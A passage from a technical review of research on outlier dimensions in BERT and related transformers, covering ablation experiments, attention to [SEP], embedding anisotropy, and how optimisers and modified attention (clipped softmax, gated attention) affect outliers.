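The effect on attention is the most important result for the hypothesis about [SEP]. Puccetti and colleagues ran one MNLI example, a pair of sentences about the capitals of ancient Egypt, through BERT-base with and without outlier dimensions 308 and 381, and compared the attention maps of all 12 heads in layer 10. Removing the dimensions eliminated the vertical bars in the intact model's maps and made diagonal patterns easier to see. The researchers attribute the clearer diagonals to softmax, which makes each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the rest of the map gets darker when the bars disappear.

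Earlier measurements had only shown that outliers and attention occur at the same tokens. Here, changing the outlier dimensions changed the attention, so the vertical patterns depend on those dimensions in some way. But this result comes from only one text and one layer, which is a small sample.

Puccetti and colleagues ran 1,500 sequences from Wikipedia through the intact model. For each token, they recorded the size of its outlier coordinate and the average attention it received from all the tokens in the sequence, then computed the correlation between the two separately for every head. The correlation was about zero for random coordinates but considerably higher on average for outlier coordinates 308 and 381, so tokens with a large value at these coordinates tend to be the ones that most other tokens attend to.

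The correlation for dimension 308 is high from the early layers on, except in the first, and falls towards the end of the network. For dimension 381, it grows around layers 4 and 5 and vanishes in the last layer. Leaving out [CLS] and [SEP] makes the results vary more from head to head but doesn't change these trends much, so the correlation is not confined to special tokens.

Some correlations in the first and last layers are negative, which Puccetti and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that vertical patterns are rarer in early layers and that the outliers matter less in late ones. Either would explain a correlation near zero, but not a negative one, where tokens with larger values receive less attention.

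The sign of the coordinate may explain the negative correlations. The main text describes the measurement as a magnitude, but the appendix mentions only "the hidden state value". If the researchers kept the sign, a negative correlation could mean that tokens with strongly negative values attract attention. The LayerNorm bias of coordinate 308 is negative in layers 1 to 3 and in layers 10 and 11, but positive in between, which roughly fits negative correlations in the early and late layers. The signs for coordinate 381 don't fit as well. Repeating the calculation with absolute values would settle the question.

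### Does accuracy fall because attention changes?

Puccetti and colleagues write in their abstract that their findings on frequency and attention explain the drop in performance. In their limitations section, they more cautiously call the attention explanation a hypothesis that merits further investigation. This caution is justified because zeroing a coordinate has several effects at once.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that up to 95% of tokens in their sample had abnormally large values at the outlier dimensions. A coordinate that is large nearly everywhere works partly as a constant. We can write the value of coordinate $c$ at token $j$ as

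$$x_{jc} = m_c + d_{jc}$$

where $m_c$ is the average over all tokens and $d_{jc}$ is the token's own deviation from it. The hypothesis about [SEP] concerns the deviation, which would make the key of [SEP] unlike the others. Zeroing the coordinate removes the constant as well.

Removing the constant from the keys has no direct effect on attention because softmax cancels it, but removing it from the queries does change attention, because a term that all queries share can produce a vertical pattern. So the bars in layer 10 might vanish because the queries have changed, even if the outlier's value at [SEP] is similar to its value at other tokens.

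The constant also contributes to every head's value vectors and to the residual addition, where a missing outlier changes all the other coordinates through LayerNorm. Suppose one coordinate of a vector is 20 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard deviation of the whole vector is then about 0.94. If the 20 becomes 0, it drops to 0.6, and LayerNorm makes every other coordinate over 50% larger. After nine layers of this, the vector for [SEP] may no longer resemble the vectors the heads in layer 10 were trained on.

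The ablation affects attention more directly than the FFN, which favours the attention route. Both groups changed only the LayerNorm after the FFN, whose output goes first to the next layer's attention. The LayerNorm after that attention keeps its own scale and bias for dimensions 308 and 381, so it can give them new values before they reach the FFN.

The layer trends are mixed evidence that the harm occurs through attention. Removing coordinate 381 does the most harm in layers 4 to 6, and its correlation with attention rises at about the same depth, which fits this explanation. But coordinate 308's correlation with attention falls towards the end of the network, where removing it harms masked-word prediction most. At least for 308, much of the damage probably occurs through something other than attention.

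### Ablations that could separate the two

Neither group ran the cleanest test, which would be to record the intact model's attention weights on each text and force the damaged model to use them. If MNLI accuracy then rose from 58.4 back to about 84, changes in the attention weights would have caused the loss. If it stayed low, the cause would lie elsewhere.

A second approach changes the outlier coordinates only at [SEP]. Within a layer, the FFN and LayerNorm treat each token separately, so a change at [SEP] can reach other tokens only through attention. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes a similar experiment on models that process text, sound and video. Disabling the outlier coordinates at every token made performance collapse. Disabling them only at the attention sink also caused a severe drop, while disabling them at other tokens,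 chosen by a different criterion, made little difference. The outliers at the sink are therefore the ones that matter in those models, but BERT may differ, since coordinates 308 and 381 are large at almost every token.

Researchers could also replace a coordinate with its average instead of zero, which keeps the constant part and removes only the differences between tokens. Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, in the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%, so accuracy depended on the large values but not on their variation from text to text.

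If BERT's outlier values were replaced with averages, the choice of average would matter. An average over all tokens would erase the difference between [SEP] and ordinary words in those dimensions, whereas separate averages for each kind of token would preserve it. If the vertical attention patterns disappeared in the first case but remained in the second, the heads would be relying on that difference. The accuracy in each case would then show how much the patterns contribute to performance.

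Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the rows of the query, key and value matrices at positions 308 and 381 and saw no significant change. By their description, this masks a feature of the block's output, so it does not directly test whether attention depends on those coordinates of the hidden state. Row 308 of the key matrix produces one of the 64 numbers in a single head's key, and coordinate 308 of the hidden state could still affect all 12 heads. An informative test would zero the weights that multiply that coordinate, as Ran-Milo and colleagues did with the keys of GPT-2.

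In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) did the opposite experiment on BERT-large, changing attention and leaving the outliers alone. They sorted the model's 384 heads into four groups by where the heads attend. About 13% were vertical heads, which attend mainly to special tokens and punctuation. The researchers disabled these heads in two ways, without retraining, and tested the model on SQuAD, which requires finding the answer to a question in a passage.

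| Change to the vertical heads | Accuracy on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| None | 82.85 |
| Attention weights set to zero, so the heads output nothing | 81.42 |
| Attention spread evenly over all tokens | 53.17 |

If a vertical head outputs nothing, accuracy barely changes, but if it starts averaging ordinary words, accuracy drops by nearly 30 points. This is good evidence that these heads mostly perform no-ops, and that the no-op protects the rest of the network. It is also compatible with the very small gradients Clark and colleagues measured for attention to [SEP], since those gradients measure only the effect of slight changes in that attention.

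If removing the outlier dimensions makes such heads spread their attention over ordinary words, that alone could lower accuracy by about as much as BERT-base lost on MNLI. An effect of that size makes the attention explanation plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that it is correct, because Guan and colleagues used a different model and task and didn't measure outliers. They also found that heads with vertical stripes aren't always idle. Another third of the heads combine stripes with broad attention, and silencing those lowered accuracy to 73.33.

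It is also unclear whether the effect depends on these particular coordinates. *Less is MoE* (2026) reports that masking twelve critical coordinates in a large language model weakened attention to the first token in the middle layers. The researchers warn that removing any sufficiently large outliers might do the same, since they didn't test comparable sets. For BERT, Puccetti and colleagues compared correlations with those of random coordinates, but their before-and-after maps show only the removal of 308 and 381. Removing other large coordinates, such as 180 and 720, would be a useful control.

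### Removing outliers from finished word vectors

The same coordinates that BERT needs while it runs can be a nuisance afterwards. Many applications take the vectors a network produces and compare them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Two words with opposite vectors, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), have a cosine similarity of −1. If both have a third coordinate of 10, their similarity rises to 99/101, or about 0.98. But (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, 1), which match in the first two coordinates, have a similarity of only 0.77. One large coordinate can therefore make all words look alike if its value is constant, or make similar words look different if its value varies.

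Researchers call a set of vectors anisotropic if they favour some directions over others, so that even randomly chosen words have a high cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to individual coordinates. Because the sum above has one term per coordinate, they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the average similarity between random tokens. In layer 11 of BERT-base, that average was 0.506, and a single coordinate contributed 88% of it. Removing that coordinate almost completely changed which words counted as similar, and the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

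Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, set the outlier coordinates to zero in the finished vectors. They called this clipping, although Wei and colleagues used that word for limiting a value. In RoBERTa they removed coordinates 77 and 588, which Puccetti and colleagues disabled inside the model. In their BERT-base the outlier was at 557, not 308 or 381. They may have used a different checkpoint, since Kovaleva and colleagues found that copies of BERT-base from two repositories have outliers in different places.

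Clipping made the vectors of both models close to isotropic and improved their sentence-similarity scores. Luo and colleagues compared two sentences by averaging the word vectors in each and taking the cosine between the averages. The score is the rank correlation between these cosines and human ratings, multiplied by 100, and they reported the best layer's score each time.

| Test | BERT | BERT, clipped | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, clipped |
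|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 58.61 | 63.06 | 56.60 | 60.61 |
| STS 2013 | 61.19 | 61.44 | 58.33 | 59.72 |
| STS 2015 | 61.15 | 67.00 | 64.39 | 66.15 |

On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, clipping raised BERT's accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4%. This gain is small, and the researchers chose the best layer and threshold on the same data they used for scoring. Even after clipping, BERT did worse on four of the five yearly STS tests than GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

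The contrast is sharpest for RoBERTa. Removing dimensions 77 and 588 in every layer of a fine-tuned model cut its STS-B score from 89.1 to 5.4, but removing them only from the final output vectors of the pre-trained model raised the score from 56.6 to 60.6. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the main reason for the opposite results is that no later layer uses the final vectors, so deleting a coordinate from them changes only how they compare with each other.

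When Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors for sentiment tasks, clipping the outlier coordinates changed accuracy by at most half a point. The classifier can learn to give a useless coordinate a small weight, whereas cosine similarity uses every coordinate at its full size.

Deleting a coordinate also discards any information it holds. Timkey and van Schijndel kept that information by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought similarities between word vectors closer to human judgements in nearly all layers of the four models they tested, apart from the early layers of BERT. Earlier studies had found that word vectors get worse in the last layers, but the standardised vectors from those layers did about as well as those from the middle of the network.

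### What the outlier dimensions encode

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the outlier dimensions that dominate cosine similarity also dominate a model's predictions. They zeroed one coordinate in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, another language model, the coordinates that dominated similarity barely affected the predictions. The mismatch between influence on similarity and influence on predictions was smaller in BERT's last layer.

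This is consistent with the collapse Kovaleva and colleagues found. They too saw little effect from changing the last layer alone. In BERT, a coordinate zeroed in one layer soon gets a new value from the next LayerNorm, so a single-layer ablation is much milder than zeroing the coordinate in every layer.

In the four models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, the values at these coordinates depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. Luo and colleagues also linked the outliers to position, and Puccetti and colleagues found that they correlate with how often a token appears in the training data.

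Fine-tuning can also give outlier dimensions information about a task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five binary GLUE tasks. They looked for coordinates of the sentence vectors with at least five times the average variance, then tried to predict the answer by applying a single threshold to the one with the highest variance. In GPT-2 this worked nearly as well as the full model, with an average score of 79.66 against 81.90. In BERT the average was 69.43, against 83.58 for the full model.

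BERT does have such information, however. On QNLI, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance, used alone, lost only 0.56% of the full model's score. But Rudman and colleagues tested the models after fine-tuning, which trains the network to make the answer easy to read from its final vectors. Their result shows where fine-tuning puts the answer, but it provides little evidence about what these coordinates did before fine-tuning, or about attention to [SEP].

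Two ablation studies reach opposite conclusions about common words. Puccetti and colleagues had BERT fill in masked words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. Without its outlier dimensions, BERT predicted frequent words more often and rare words less often, and it chose more nouns, punctuation marks and prepositions. RoBERTa also shifted towards frequent tokens, most of all the end-of-text marker.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found the reverse in most of the eight large language models they tested. They zeroed between 4 and 38 outlier coordinates in the last layer only. In Pythia-12B, accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, but the number of different words it predicted over 50,000 texts rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept the outlier coordinates and zeroed everything else, the model predicted "the" for almost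 a third of the texts. The outliers constantly push predictions towards common words, and the other coordinates outweigh that push when a rarer word fits the context.

Macocco and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from the type of model and the definition of an outlier. The choice of layers to ablate probably matters too. Zeroing a dimension in the last layer removes its direct effect on the output but leaves the processing of context intact. Zeroing it in every layer of BERT damages that processing, and a model that can't use the context does best by guessing a common word. Zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT's last layer alone, then counting how often it predicts each word, would test this explanation.

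## Retraining on altered data: word frequency, separators and position

Ablating coordinates in a trained network shows which ones it relies on, but not why training made them extreme. To find out why, researchers have tracked outliers as they form and retrained small models on altered text. One explanation from this work is that outliers reflect how often words occur, and another is that they reflect where words appear in the input. The experiments behind both have serious weaknesses. A third explanation, based on the optimiser that adjusts the weights, has better support, though mostly from models other than BERT.

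### When outliers appear

Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium model, with 8 layers and 512 coordinates, from random weights on a collection of books and saved a copy every 2,000 steps. The scales and biases of its output LayerNorms began to drift from their starting values after about 50,000 steps. By the end of training, one coordinate, 417, had both a scale and a bias more than three standard deviations from the mean.

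The training loss started to fall at about the same time, so the outliers might have helped the network learn. But Puccetti and colleagues point out that both events coincided with the end of warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak. A high learning rate could have caused both.

To follow training for longer, they used MultiBERT, a public set of BERT-base models trained from different random starting weights and saved at intervals up to two million steps. In the model they chose, the outlier dimensions were 218 and 674 at every checkpoint. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI and then removed these dimensions. Removing 218 lowered accuracy from step 80,000 onward, and the drop grew until about one million steps, when the intact model scored 83.5%. Over the next million steps, the intact model improved by only about one point, while accuracy without 218 fluctuated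 and slowly rose.

Bondarenko and colleagues claim that outliers keep growing for as long as training continues. In these results, the damage from removing a coordinate did not keep growing steadily, but that damage measures how much the network depends on the coordinate rather than the coordinate's size. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked size in a language model with 24 billion parameters. The model's largest activations rose quickly early in training, then gradually shrank as the learning rate fell. Outliers therefore do not always keep growing, although that model is pre-norm and far larger than BERT.

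The outlier coordinates also differ between training runs. This is expected because swapping two coordinates throughout a network leaves its output unchanged, so the task cannot determine whether an outlier appears at coordinate 308 or 309. That must depend on the random starting weights.

### Common words have larger outliers

Puccetti and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through BERT-base and compared the size of each token's outlier coordinates with how often that token occurs in a corpus like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher for coordinates 308 and 381 than for random ones, peaking at about 0.5. In a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, it peaked at about 0.3.

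The two coordinates have different profiles across the layers:

- For 381, the correlation is near zero in the first and last layers and high in the middle. Without special tokens, it peaks in layers 4 to 6, where removing 381 also does the most harm.
- For 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and weak in the late ones, where removing 308 does the most harm to masked-word prediction.

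RoBERTa has a similar pair of dimensions. Its dimension 588 behaves like BERT's 381, and its 77 like BERT's 308. The overall trend in BERT stays the same when [CLS] and [SEP] are left out, so these two unusual tokens alone don't explain the correlation.

A correlation of 0.5 means that frequency accounts for a quarter of the variation in outlier size, and only in the layer where the correlation is strongest. Word frequencies are very uneven, so if the calculation used raw counts, as the description suggests, a few tokens such as "the" and the comma would largely determine the result. Common tokens also tend to carry little content, which could be the real cause of their large values. For dimension 308, frequency can't easily explain the late layers, since the damage is greatest where the correlation is weakest.

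### Three models from one starting point

To test whether frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same random starting weights. Each received 327,500 training steps on sequences of up to 256 tokens. Only the preparation of the text differed:

- The sentence model had a [SEP] after every sentence and at the end of every sequence.
- The chunk model had a single [SEP] at the end of each 256-token sequence, which cut the number of separators roughly tenfold.
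- The rare-word model had a [SEP] after every sentence, but half the occurrences of frequent words were swapped for random rare ones. A word counted as frequent if it made up more than one in 100,000 tokens.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on MNLI and removed its outlier dimensions one at a time.

| Model | Intact | Without the most damaging outlier | Without the other outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
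| Sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 (coordinate 378) | 78.8 (coordinate 281) |
| Chunk | 79.2 | 47.4 (coordinate 378) | None with a clear effect |
| Rare-word | 76.8 | 74.4 (coordinate 362) | 75.8 (coordinate 353) |

They conclude that the frequency distribution of tokens contributes to outliers, and that [SEP] is part of the effect because it is so common.

Across the three models, the number of separators doesn't predict the damage from removing outliers, which fits poorly with the second half of that conclusion. If frequent separators produced outliers, removing nine tenths of the separators in the chunk model should have made its outliers less important. Instead, the damage from removing coordinate 378 rose from 12.7 points to 31.8. The rare-word model had as many separators as the sentence model, but removing any single outlier did no more than 2.4 points of damage.

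Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a network with only one outlier relies on it more heavily. The table can't confirm this, because they didn't remove both of the sentence model's outliers together. In BERT-base, removing both outlier dimensions together hurt performance far more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, so removing the sentence model's pair might do nearly as much damage as removing the chunk model's single outlier. The same test is missing for the rare-word model, where removing the worst outlier does only slightly less damage than removing dimension 308 does in BERT-base.

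The chunk model is less of a problem for the no-op hypothesis than for the frequency account. With one [SEP] per 256 tokens, the separator still makes up 0.4% of the text, about 390 times the researchers' threshold for a frequent word. More importantly, every token can still attend to a [SEP], so every head has somewhere to put unwanted attention.

Having fewer separators even makes a no-op slightly harder. Suppose a head gives 99.9% of its attention to separators in a sequence of 256 tokens. If ten separators share this equally, each needs a score above the other tokens' by

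$$\ln\left(\frac{0.999/10}{0.001/246}\right) \approx 10.1$$

A single separator needs a lead of

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.999}{0.001/255}\right) \approx 12.4$$

If the lead comes from outliers, the chunk model depends on them somewhat more. This is consistent with the result, but Puccetti and colleagues didn't report attention maps or activation sizes for these three models, so we don't know whether either differed.

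The rare-word model is the best evidence that word frequency matters, but its training text was badly damaged. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so the words below the one-in-100,000 threshold can together make up at most 30% of the text. Frequent words therefore make up at least 70%, and replacing half of them turns at least 35% of the text into random rare words.

Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the outliers may matter less simply because this model is weaker. That is plausible, since removing outliers had little effect on early MultiBERT checkpoints, which were also weaker when intact. The experiment also has only one training run per condition, and chance may affect the number of outliers. The BERT-medium that Kovaleva and colleagues trained developed one outlier dimension, while the published BERT-medium has two.

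A better test would alter the text less. Researchers could replace each occurrence of "the" with one of a hundred interchangeable symbols chosen at random, and do the same for other common words. This would make word frequencies more even without removing any information from the text. Doing the same for [SEP] would separate the effect of its role as a boundary marker from the effect of its frequency.

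### Proteins, speech and images

Puccetti and colleagues also looked for outliers in ESM, a transformer trained on protein sequences, and Wav2Vec, trained on audio. They found none, and suggest this is because these models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, compared with tens of thousands for language models. With so few tokens, each one is common, so the explanation must depend on the contrast between common and rare tokens. The paper gives no measurements for either model, and both models differ from BERT in much more than vocabulary.

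A vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as BERT processes tokens, did have outliers. Removing coordinates 187 and 759 lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 categories, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% on one with ten. Image patches have no word frequencies, so the frequency explanation would need a visual counterpart to frequent words, such as patches of plain background.

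In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues compared optimisers by training a simple feed-forward network, which has no tokens or attention, to classify images. Outlier features still appeared, and they were stronger with Adam than with plain gradient descent. So some outliers can form without a large or skewed vocabulary or a separator, though word frequency may still influence those in BERT.

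### Do outliers come from position?

Luo and colleagues proposed a different origin, the position vectors in BERT's input. In their copy of BERT-base, coordinate 557 held the lowest value in 96.6% of all token vectors. The vector for the first position has its lowest value at 557, but those for other positions don't have this outlier, and neither do the token or segment vectors. Luo and colleagues argue that LayerNorm spreads the outlier to all positions and the residual additions carry it into higher layers.

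[CLS] always comes first in BERT's input, so a special vector for position one is also a special vector for [CLS]. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the highest in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onwards, so its value does little to identify a token's position.

As further evidence, Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden state. They scored each coordinate by the size of the product of its value and its classifier weight, and the outliers scored highest. However, this measure tends to give higher scores to large coordinates. The classifier also had no bias term, so it may have used a large, nearly constant coordinate as a substitute. A bias term would help it predict early positions more often, which are more common because few sentences are long.

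The strongest evidence in "Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings" comes from two RoBERTa-base models trained on Wikipedia for 200,000 steps, one with position vectors and one without. In the model with position vectors, coordinate 81 held the highest value in 82.56% of token vectors. The other model had no such outlier.

However, the second model barely learned to predict words. Its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the first, so it typically gave the right word a probability of about 1 in 354 instead of 1 in 4. Without position vectors, an encoder like BERT can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Kovaleva and colleagues saw outliers emerge around the time the loss began to fall, so a model that never gets past this early stage may lack outliers for that reason alone. A fairer test would supply word order another way, such as by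 adjusting attention scores according to the distance between tokens.

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether BERT's input layer causes the extreme values in later layers. They set selected weights to zero in the token, segment and position vectors and in the LayerNorm that follows, and concluded that the input layer isn't the cause. The outliers in a trained BERT therefore don't need to come from the position vectors, though position might still have helped create them during training.

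Puccetti and colleagues reply to Luo and colleagues that token frequency and position may both play a role, because one outlier dimension does the most harm in the middle layers and the other in the late layers. This is a weak argument for position, because they expect position to matter more in the early layers. Frequency and position are also hard to separate in BERT, since the most frequent tokens have the most regular positions.

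### The optimiser

Neither word frequency nor position explains why the extreme values fall in single coordinates. A direction spread over all 768 coordinates could produce the same attention scores, as shown earlier algebraically.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) first replaced LayerNorm in a 200-million-parameter language model with a version that has a single scale for all coordinates. The model performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme. Next, they inserted random rotations between the layers' blocks and the running sum that links them, so that the blocks and the sum could use different axes. When all the blocks shared one set of axes, outliers appeared along those axes but not in the running sum. When every block had its own axes, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models with rotations learned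 as well as the original, so a language model of this size does not need single-coordinate outliers.

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam by process of elimination, though they said their case was not conclusive. Suppose two parameters have steady gradients of 3 and 4. Plain gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam rescales each gradient separately, so it moves both by about the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes 5 and 0, Adam moves along the first axis only. Adam's direction therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

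Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD, a form of plain gradient descent. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but the resulting model had no outliers. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same contrast in a small GPT-2, though their SGD model was also the worst at predicting text. The Caples and Neuhaus experiment is smaller but more convincing, because its two models reached the same loss.

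He and colleagues show that a model can avoid outliers without learning slowly. They used SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam along rotated axes, which it updates during training. They trained a 125-million-parameter language model on books and Wikipedia, the same two kinds of text as BERT. The model had much weaker outliers with SOAP than with Adam, and predicted text slightly better. Storing its weights and activations in 8 bits raised its perplexity from 14.80 to 16.43 with SOAP, and from 15.40 to 59.0 with Adam. Word frequencies were the same in both runs, so they alone can't be enough to produce strong outliers.

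| Experiment | Parameters | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caples and Neuhaus | 12 million | Over 103 | About 3 (SGD) |
| Kaul and colleagues | 130 million | 140 | About 3 (SGD) |
| He and colleagues | 125 million | 61.4 | 5.1 (SOAP) |

The SGD figures match a normal distribution. He and colleagues compute kurtosis from the typical size of each coordinate, with a minimum of 1, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others. They also found that a lower learning rate weakens outliers, which is consistent with outliers appearing at the end of warm-up in BERT-medium. Outliers appeared in both pre-norm and post-norm models, so BERT's post-norm design doesn't prevent them.

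An identity from He and colleagues helps to explain what the optimiser contributes. Let $X$ hold the hidden states of $n$ tokens with $d$ coordinates each, scaled so that the average squared value is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\text{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \neq j} \left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} \left(X X^\top\right)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right side is large when different tokens have similar vectors. The left side splits that total between kurtosis, which measures outliers, and correlations between coordinates. If all tokens in a 768-coordinate model had the same vector, the kurtosis would be 768 if only one coordinate were nonzero, and 1 if all coordinates had the same magnitude. Similarity between tokens makes strong outliers possible, and the optimiser affects whether they occur. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with a variant of Adam, the layer with the strongest outliers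 also had the most similar token vectors.

This fits BERT's outlier dimensions, which are large at almost every token. It is also compatible with the other explanations, because word frequency, position or the need for a no-op could lead the network to develop a strong direction shared across tokens, or one that sets [SEP] apart. Adam could then concentrate that direction in one coordinate.

Su and colleagues report in their survey that researchers have identified optimisers such as Adam as a primary source of outliers. Other factors also matter, because changing the optimiser isn't always enough to remove them, and training with Adam doesn't always produce large ones. Qiu and colleagues kept Adam but added a small learned gate after each normalisation layer of a language model, which lowered its largest activation from 2,800 to 430.

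Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, took the opposite approach, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Muon. This optimiser adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each weight separately. A version trained entirely with Muon still had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 361, compared with 1,819 for Adam. It fell to 0.04 only when they also gave all coordinates a single normalisation scale and added a learned projection next to the word embeddings. Elhage and colleagues had found that a single scale makes no difference under Adam. Both results make sense if Adam and separate scales can each favour particular coordinates even when the other is removed.

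Park and colleagues then trained the full version on a trillion tokens. It stayed free of outliers, but its heads still concentrated their attention on a few tokens. Attention sinks therefore don't require outliers in single coordinates, at least in that model. If the same holds for BERT, its heads may use outliers to attend to [SEP] only because training with Adam produced them.

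## Retraining with altered attention: no-ops without outliers

Changing the optimiser can stop outliers from forming, but it doesn't show what the outliers do in a network that has them. According to the no-op hypothesis, heads depend on large activations because softmax never gives any token a weight of zero. If so, a head with another way to add nothing shouldn't need outliers, and outliers shouldn't grow even when the network is trained with Adam on the usual text. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this prediction in 2023 with two changes to attention, clipped softmax and gated attention.

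### Two other ways to do nothing

Clipped softmax slightly stretches the ordinary attention weights, then cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\alpha_{ij} + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The upper stretch $\zeta$ is at least 1 and the lower stretch $\gamma$ is at most 0. With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.025$, a weight $\alpha$ becomes $1.025\alpha - 0.025$ before clipping, so every weight below $0.025/1.025 \approx 0.0244$ becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.0078. All 128 weights then become zero, and so does the head's output, including the value bias that an ordinary head always adds in full.

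This kind of no-op needs neither a separator nor any difference between the scores. A head can also keep using [SEP]. If it gives [SEP] 0.9 of its attention and splits the rest equally among the other 127 tokens, [SEP] keeps 0.8975 and the others drop to exactly zero. For this, the score for [SEP] has to be only 7 higher than the others.

Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

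$$o'_i = \text{sigmoid}\big(g(x_i)\big)\, o_i$$

Each head has its own gate $g$, a very small network that takes as input 64 of the 768 coordinates of token $i$'s hidden state. The simplest version has 64 weights and a bias, which adds 9,360 parameters to BERT-base. Because the gate depends on the token that the head is updating, a head for direct objects could update "gallon" and add almost nothing to "of". Like a softmax, a sigmoid never reaches zero, but an input of −7 reduces the head's output to about 0.1% of its ungated value.

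### Results on BERT-base

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch on books and Wikipedia, twice for each type of attention, and measured how well it predicted masked words. The table shows each method at its best setting.

| Attention | Perplexity, full precision | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Perplexity, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
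| Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| Gated attention | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |

Both changes removed most of the outliers without making the full-precision model worse at its training task. The text, the optimiser and the rest of the network stayed the same, so this is the best evidence so far that the way BERT's attention heads perform no-ops is a cause of its outliers.

The largest activation and the kurtosis were measured at the attention layers' outputs, but the hypothesis places the source of the outliers in the FFN. The W8A8 scores largely make up for this mismatch. Bondarenko and colleagues quantized every activation before the final linear layer, so extreme values left in the FFN outputs would probably have ruined those scores.

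The gated model in the table, whose gate has a hidden layer of four units, was the best of seven designs, though its largest activation varied considerably between the two runs. With the simplest gate, the largest activation ranged from 71 to 177 and the W8A8 perplexity from 4.88 to 5.15, depending on how far open the gates were at the start of training. All seven designs did far better than ordinary softmax, but the size of the improvement depended on the design.

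How open the gates are at the start of training also affects both outliers and accuracy. In a six-layer BERT, gates that started almost fully open left the model with strong outliers, much like ordinary attention. Gates that started almost closed prevented outliers but made the model worse at predicting words. A better no-op therefore helps only if the model learns to use it during training.

### Why clipping at zero matters

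The results for different lower stretches show how much clipping the model needs. The third column compares each cut-off with an even share of attention over 128 tokens, which is 0.0078 per token.

| Lower stretch | Weights below this become zero | Multiple of an even share | Largest activation | Perplexity, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 735 | 1,294 |
| −0.003 | 0.0030 | 0.4 | 688 | 636 |
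| −0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.6 | 407 | 75.3 |
| −0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.3 | 198 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | 0.0148 | 1.9 | 38.9 | 4.54 |
| −0.025 | 0.0244 | 3.1 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| −0.04 | 0.0385 | 4.9 | 19.8 | 4.65 |

A head can produce zero output by spreading its attention evenly only if the cut-off is above each token's equal share. The cut-off passes that share between the −0.005 and −0.01 settings. The outliers shrink most around that point, as the hypothesis predicts. They are already smaller at −0.005, perhaps because a head that attends to [SEP] can give many of the other tokens zero attention at that setting.

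Clipping at one has no such effect. With an upper stretch of 1.03 and no lower stretch, the largest activation was 741 and the W8A8 perplexity was 1,469, about the same as with ordinary softmax. If a head gives 0.98 of its attention to [SEP], the upper stretch raises this to 1, but the other tokens still share about 0.02, so their vectors still contribute to the output. Clipping also stops the gradient for any weight it cuts off. Clipping at zero stops it for the other tokens, but clipping at one stops it only for [SEP], so the other tokens keep passing a gradient that could push the scores further apart.

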